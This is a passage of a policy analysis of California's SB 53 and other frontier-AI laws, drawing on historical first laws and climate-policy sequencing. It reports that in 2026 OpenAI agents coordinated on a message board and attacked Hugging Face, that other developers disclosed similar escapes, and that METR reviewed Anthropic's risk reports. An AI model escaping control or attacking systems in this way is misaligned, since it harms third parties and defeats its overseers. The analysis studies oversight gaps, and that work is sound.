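| Cigarettes, 1965 | Not on labels, and not on advertising warnings before mid-1969 | Not on labels; the FTC could act on advertising from mid-1969 | Accepted the law to avoid advertising rules | A stronger label and a broadcast ban in under 5 years; FDA control after 44 |
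| Cars, 1965 | From 1967 only California could; others could copy it from 1977 | Yes, both federal and Californian regulators | Wanted uniform national rules | A much stricter national law after 5 years |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Mostly yes | On paper, but hardly at all after 1991 | Resisted at first, later backed reform | A major reform after 40 years |
| Spam, 2003 | Only against deception | Only on details | Supported the law | No stronger federal law in almost 23 years |

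Four cases can't settle much, especially since these were chosen for their resemblance to the AI dispute and not at random from all first laws. The cigarette and chemical cases may also be famous partly because their first laws stayed weak for so long, since historians would pay less attention to a modest law that Congress improved after two years.

With so few cases, a feature can also fit by luck. If coin tosses had decided whether each law had each of the three features, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one feature perfectly matched, in the expected direction, which laws Congress strengthened within about five years. What would have happened without each law is also a matter of historical judgment, which is firmest for cigarettes and spam, where the stronger rules existed in writing.

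Whether a first law overrode state rules is a poor guide to whether, or how soon, a stronger one followed. The spam and cigarette laws both overrode state rules, but Congress strengthened the cigarette law within five years and nothing stronger followed the spam law. The chemicals law left states mostly free to make their own rules, yet strengthening it took forty years. That freedom eventually helped bring about the reform, but slowly, because each state had to act on one chemical or group of chemicals at a time, and manufacturers could tolerate a few such rules.

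Industry support for a first law is an even poorer guide to whether Congress will strengthen it. Tobacco companies, automakers and email marketers all wanted or accepted a federal law that spared them something worse, and Congress soon strengthened two of those three laws. The chemical industry resisted its law, which then stayed weak for decades. Companies rarely ask Congress to regulate them unless a stricter rule is close, so their support is better evidence of what a law might displace than of what will follow it.

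The outcomes in these four cases best match whether an agency had the practical power to tighten the rules. Federal and California regulators could keep revising car standards. Once the bar on cigarette advertising rules was due to expire, the FTC and FCC could threaten cigarette companies with stricter rules than Congress might pass. By contrast, the EPA lost most of its practical power over existing chemicals in 1991, and the FTC never had the power to require consent for marketing email.

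This match depends on classifying two cases generously. The EPA had the power to ban chemicals on paper, and the FTC regained its freedom only because Congress had put an end date in the cigarette law. Either case could reasonably be classified the other way, and the match would then no longer be perfect. An agency's real power may also reflect that Congress was already willing to regulate, in which case that willingness would explain the later law more than the agency does.

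If the pattern holds for AI, New York's law has better prospects of being tightened than California's, because New York has an office that can write regulations. The federal FRONTIER Act would also give an official that kind of power, but a few words in a statute can make it unusable, as happened with TSCA. The bill calls for weighing benefits against risks, so a developer could ask a court to make the government prove that the risks outweigh the benefits before tightening any requirement, much as the asbestos industry used TSCA's phrase "least burdensome".

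The car law also suggests a compromise on preemption. Congress could stop most states from writing their own frontier AI rules but exempt one, such as California, and let the others copy its text exactly. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, and the stricter set could still spread to other states. But the exempt state shouldn't need federal permission for each new rule, because that requirement gave two administrations and a Congress the means to take away California's car standards.

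## How a first law can lead to stronger ones

A modest law makes a stricter bill easier to veto, but before that bill reaches a governor, the law may also have changed what officials know and who is pressing them for stricter rules. Many supporters of AI disclosure laws are counting on those changes.

### From disclosure to stricter rules

Suppose a disclosure law requires ten developers to publish how they test their models for dangerous abilities. A year later, officials can see that seven of the ten run a particular test. A bill requiring that test is then easier to write, and opponents will struggle to call it impractical.

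Officials learn this only if somebody in government reads the documents. A disclosure law gives an agency a reason to hire people to read them, and those people should get better at spotting weak answers with practice. California shows small signs of this. According to the contributor list in Ziosi, one of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another writer has gone to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing for expertise with the companies it oversees.

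Companies' interests can also change. If a test became mandatory, the seven developers that already run it would pay nothing extra, while their three rivals would have to start paying for it, so the seven might support the requirement. But they would probably not support rules that require more than they already do. Laws that depend on their support can therefore bring the worst companies up to the standard of the others without making the best ones safer.

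A law can also create groups that want stronger rules. Testing firms and auditors gain business, and executives have a legal reason to listen to their safety staff. In the bargaining model, all these changes together must raise the governor's preferred strictness by more than half of what the first law added. Otherwise the sponsor would have done better to start from nothing.

### What happened in climate policy

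Climate policy is the best-studied example of sequencing, in which weaker measures come first to make stronger ones possible. Many economists have long thought that pricing carbon is the cheapest way to cut emissions. But *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) points out that most support for green technology came before any direct carbon price. Germany guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity from 2000, and the European Union's carbon market opened in 2005. California set a renewable electricity requirement in 2002, adopted a binding limit on emissions in 2006 and opened its carbon market several years later.

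Meckling and colleagues argue that this order worked politically because the early measures made clean technology cheaper and built industries with an interest in further emissions cuts. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* calls the result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. Clean energy companies support stricter climate policy, which helps them grow and gives them more influence over the next policy.

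*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) identifies four barriers to strict climate policy: cost, opposition from established industries, weak or mistrusted institutions, and the risk that pollution will move to places with looser rules. An early policy helps if it lowers one barrier without raising the others.

The lowest limit decides how strict policy can be. Suppose that, on a 10-point scale, high costs limit policy to 3, industry opposition limits it to 5 and weak institutions limit it to 7. If subsidies for clean technology remove the cost limit, policy can rise only to 5. Likewise, if ignorance about AI risks limits SB 53 to 3 and the governor's resistance limits it to 4, perfect information would raise it only to 4. For bans on risky releases, resistance from the governors of California and New York appears to have been the tighter limit.

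There is also evidence against relying on this process:

- Carbon prices covered only about 13 per cent of global emissions in 2016, according to Pahle and colleagues, and were generally low.
- In Germany, the charge on electricity bills that paid for renewables rose from about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to almost 7 cents in 2017, which made the policy harder to defend.
- The US Congress passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022 and ended many of them early in 2025, although much of the new investment had gone to districts whose representatives voted for the cuts.

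Meckling and colleagues warn that early policies can give companies excessive profits and lock a country into an inefficient approach. Pahle and colleagues accept that a flawed first policy could prevent stricter ones, and that it is hard to prove an early policy caused a later one. Their working paper and the article that followed, *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018), both draw on California and Germany. These are two of the most advanced places on climate policy, so they can't show how often a weak first policy fails to lead to stronger ones.

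Sequencing is less promising for AI than for climate policy. Subsidies for solar power strengthened the rivals of coal and gas companies. SB 53 gives little to anyone except a few compliance specialists, while the companies it regulates are growing quickly and can spend more on lobbying each year. Audit requirements would be more like the solar subsidies, because they would pay an industry to check the developers.

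### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers have published safety frameworks, and if they materially change one, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when a company weakens a promise, but nobody can stop it. In July, the public radio station KQED reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, that many developers were quietly walking back safety commitments. Some commitments also fall outside the law. Anthropic, for example, published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

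The incident rules failed their first big test, the attack on Hugging Face in July. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The attack didn't kill or injure anyone, so it didn't fit the categories for tampering with model weights or losing control of a model. It also didn't cause the 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, that another category requires. That left the category for models that deceive their developers. LawAI thought the attack might meet part of that definition but found it much less clear that the attack qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta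 disclosed similar escapes within days and that none of these events triggered the law. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and outside investigators.

SB 53 may still have helped by failing so visibly. Legislators could ask the responsible official why a law about AI incidents had not covered this one, and his answer pointed to a gap that a short bill could close. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that Senator Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original bill, and Wiener now had an example to support that view. OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, which is roughly what supporters of sequencing would predict, although OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation.

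None of this produced an audit requirement in 2026. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). At that point, California had a voluntary assessment scheme. Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Representative Daniel Didech of Illinois had meanwhile called on AI companies to agree to a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

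Enforcement has mostly relied on laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His November lawsuit relies on older laws, and the state does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53.

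### What the yearly state reports can show

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Under the California Legislature's text of the statute, the office must combine the incidents, remove names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, even a short description might identify one, so the report will probably be vague.

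A report of zero incidents would show very little. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators. If none of them injured anyone or met the definition of deception, the state could accurately report zero incidents for a year that included them all. Companies might also not have reported incidents that qualified.

A count above zero would be much more informative, because the definition is so narrow that every genuine case would involve an injury or death, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. Comparing years will be harder. If the count rises from two to six, AI may have become more dangerous, but companies may also be running more models or reporting more honestly.

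The Attorney General must publish similar totals for reports from whistleblowers, which could serve as a rough check. If safety staff report many dangers in a year with no official incidents, legislators should suspect that the definition of an incident leaves some dangers out. Neither published report includes the confidential summaries that companies send about risks from internal use, so a few state officials may know a good deal that most legislators don't.

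### An outside check on Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews show more clearly what disclosure leaves out. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Anthropic let it compare a private version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) with the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version but put it at less than double. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below double. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above double.

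The number mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". SB 53 would probably not have required this correction, because it exempts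 reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's central estimate was below two.

Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found a more basic problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. The company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and someone who read only the report could not have found this. METR also thought the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it accepted that conclusion on other evidence.

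On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went further, reporting that most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, so the review may not have prompted this statement. Strikingly, the news came in a document for investors and not through California's AI law.

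METR's access still depended on Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster, so readers had to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic made no redactions to an October review of another part of the report, but it could have vetoed publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's review of the risk report's research section assessed models from mid-July but appeared almost four months later. A legal duty could guarantee access and set deadlines, and it would apply to companies that would never invite METR in. Illinois's audits will have that legal backing, but they check only whether a company follows its own framework.

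### The stricter law in Europe

Many of the companies that SB 53 covers already have stronger duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe how they approach such work.

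These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. It is still uncertain whether the Commission will use these powers against large American companies.

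Europe passed the AI Act without first passing a disclosure law for frontier models, so a strict law doesn't need a weak one before it. But the Act could help sponsors of similar rules in California. A developer that already evaluates its models to comply with the Act can reuse much of that work, which weakens the objection that American rules would cost too much. The Act can't fully replace American rules, because it applies to models that companies put on the European market. It may not cover a system that a company is still testing internally in San Francisco, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

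### Clauses that let a law grow

An agency with the power to update a law's definitions, as the European Commission has under the AI Act, can respond to new technology without waiting for legislators. But it may never use the power, and if the statute lets it only raise thresholds, the law's coverage can only shrink. A court may also demand so much proof that the power becomes useless, as happened to the US chemicals law in 1991. California's legislators removed the power to update definitions from SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services can, by rule, let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of California's, but only if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. It can't use this power to tighten the state's own standard.

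Under SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the law and makes recommendations every year. This gives legislators a regular occasion to reopen the law, although they can ignore the recommendations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The committee's list doesn't include "critical safety incident", the definition that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported, so the department could meet all its obligations under the law without mentioning that problem.

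An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review, because the law ends if they do nothing. That gives some leverage to supporters of stricter rules, but just as much to opponents who would be happy to see the law lapse. Even a popular law can expire by accident. A federal law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed during the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, and Congress revived it weeks later. A safer design would put the date only on clauses that restrict other rules, as Congress did in 1965 when it barred requirements for warnings in cigarette advertising. SB 53 has no expiry date. Under this design, its ban on local rules would expire while the companies' duties continued.

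Legislators could also write the stronger duties into the first law and have them take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. People who disagree about how soon that will happen could support this, since those who think it is decades away would expect the duties to impose little burden until then. Companies already do something similar voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI found its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused some internal work on it.

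The ability is hard to measure. METR's main benchmark analysis found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law required audits once the pace of progress doubled, a regulator who had to prove the doubling would probably lose. A regulator who only had to show that a doubling was plausible would win, but might also impose audits on a company that hadn't reached the threshold. The statute therefore has to specify who bears the uncertainty. SB 53 does this only in part. Large developers must explain how they define and assess their own thresholds, but the state sets none, and companies can change theirs, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research between its last two risk reports.

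Finally, a law can expressly permit stricter ones. This matters most in a federal statute, where it reduces the risk that a court will find that the statute overrides state rules. New York and Illinois didn't need California's permission to go further, and one legislature can't stop a later one from strengthening its law. SB 53 contains no general permission for stricter rules, and its ban on local rules prevents cities and counties from adopting their own. Even with permission, a state that wants to require audits still needs a governor who will sign the bill.
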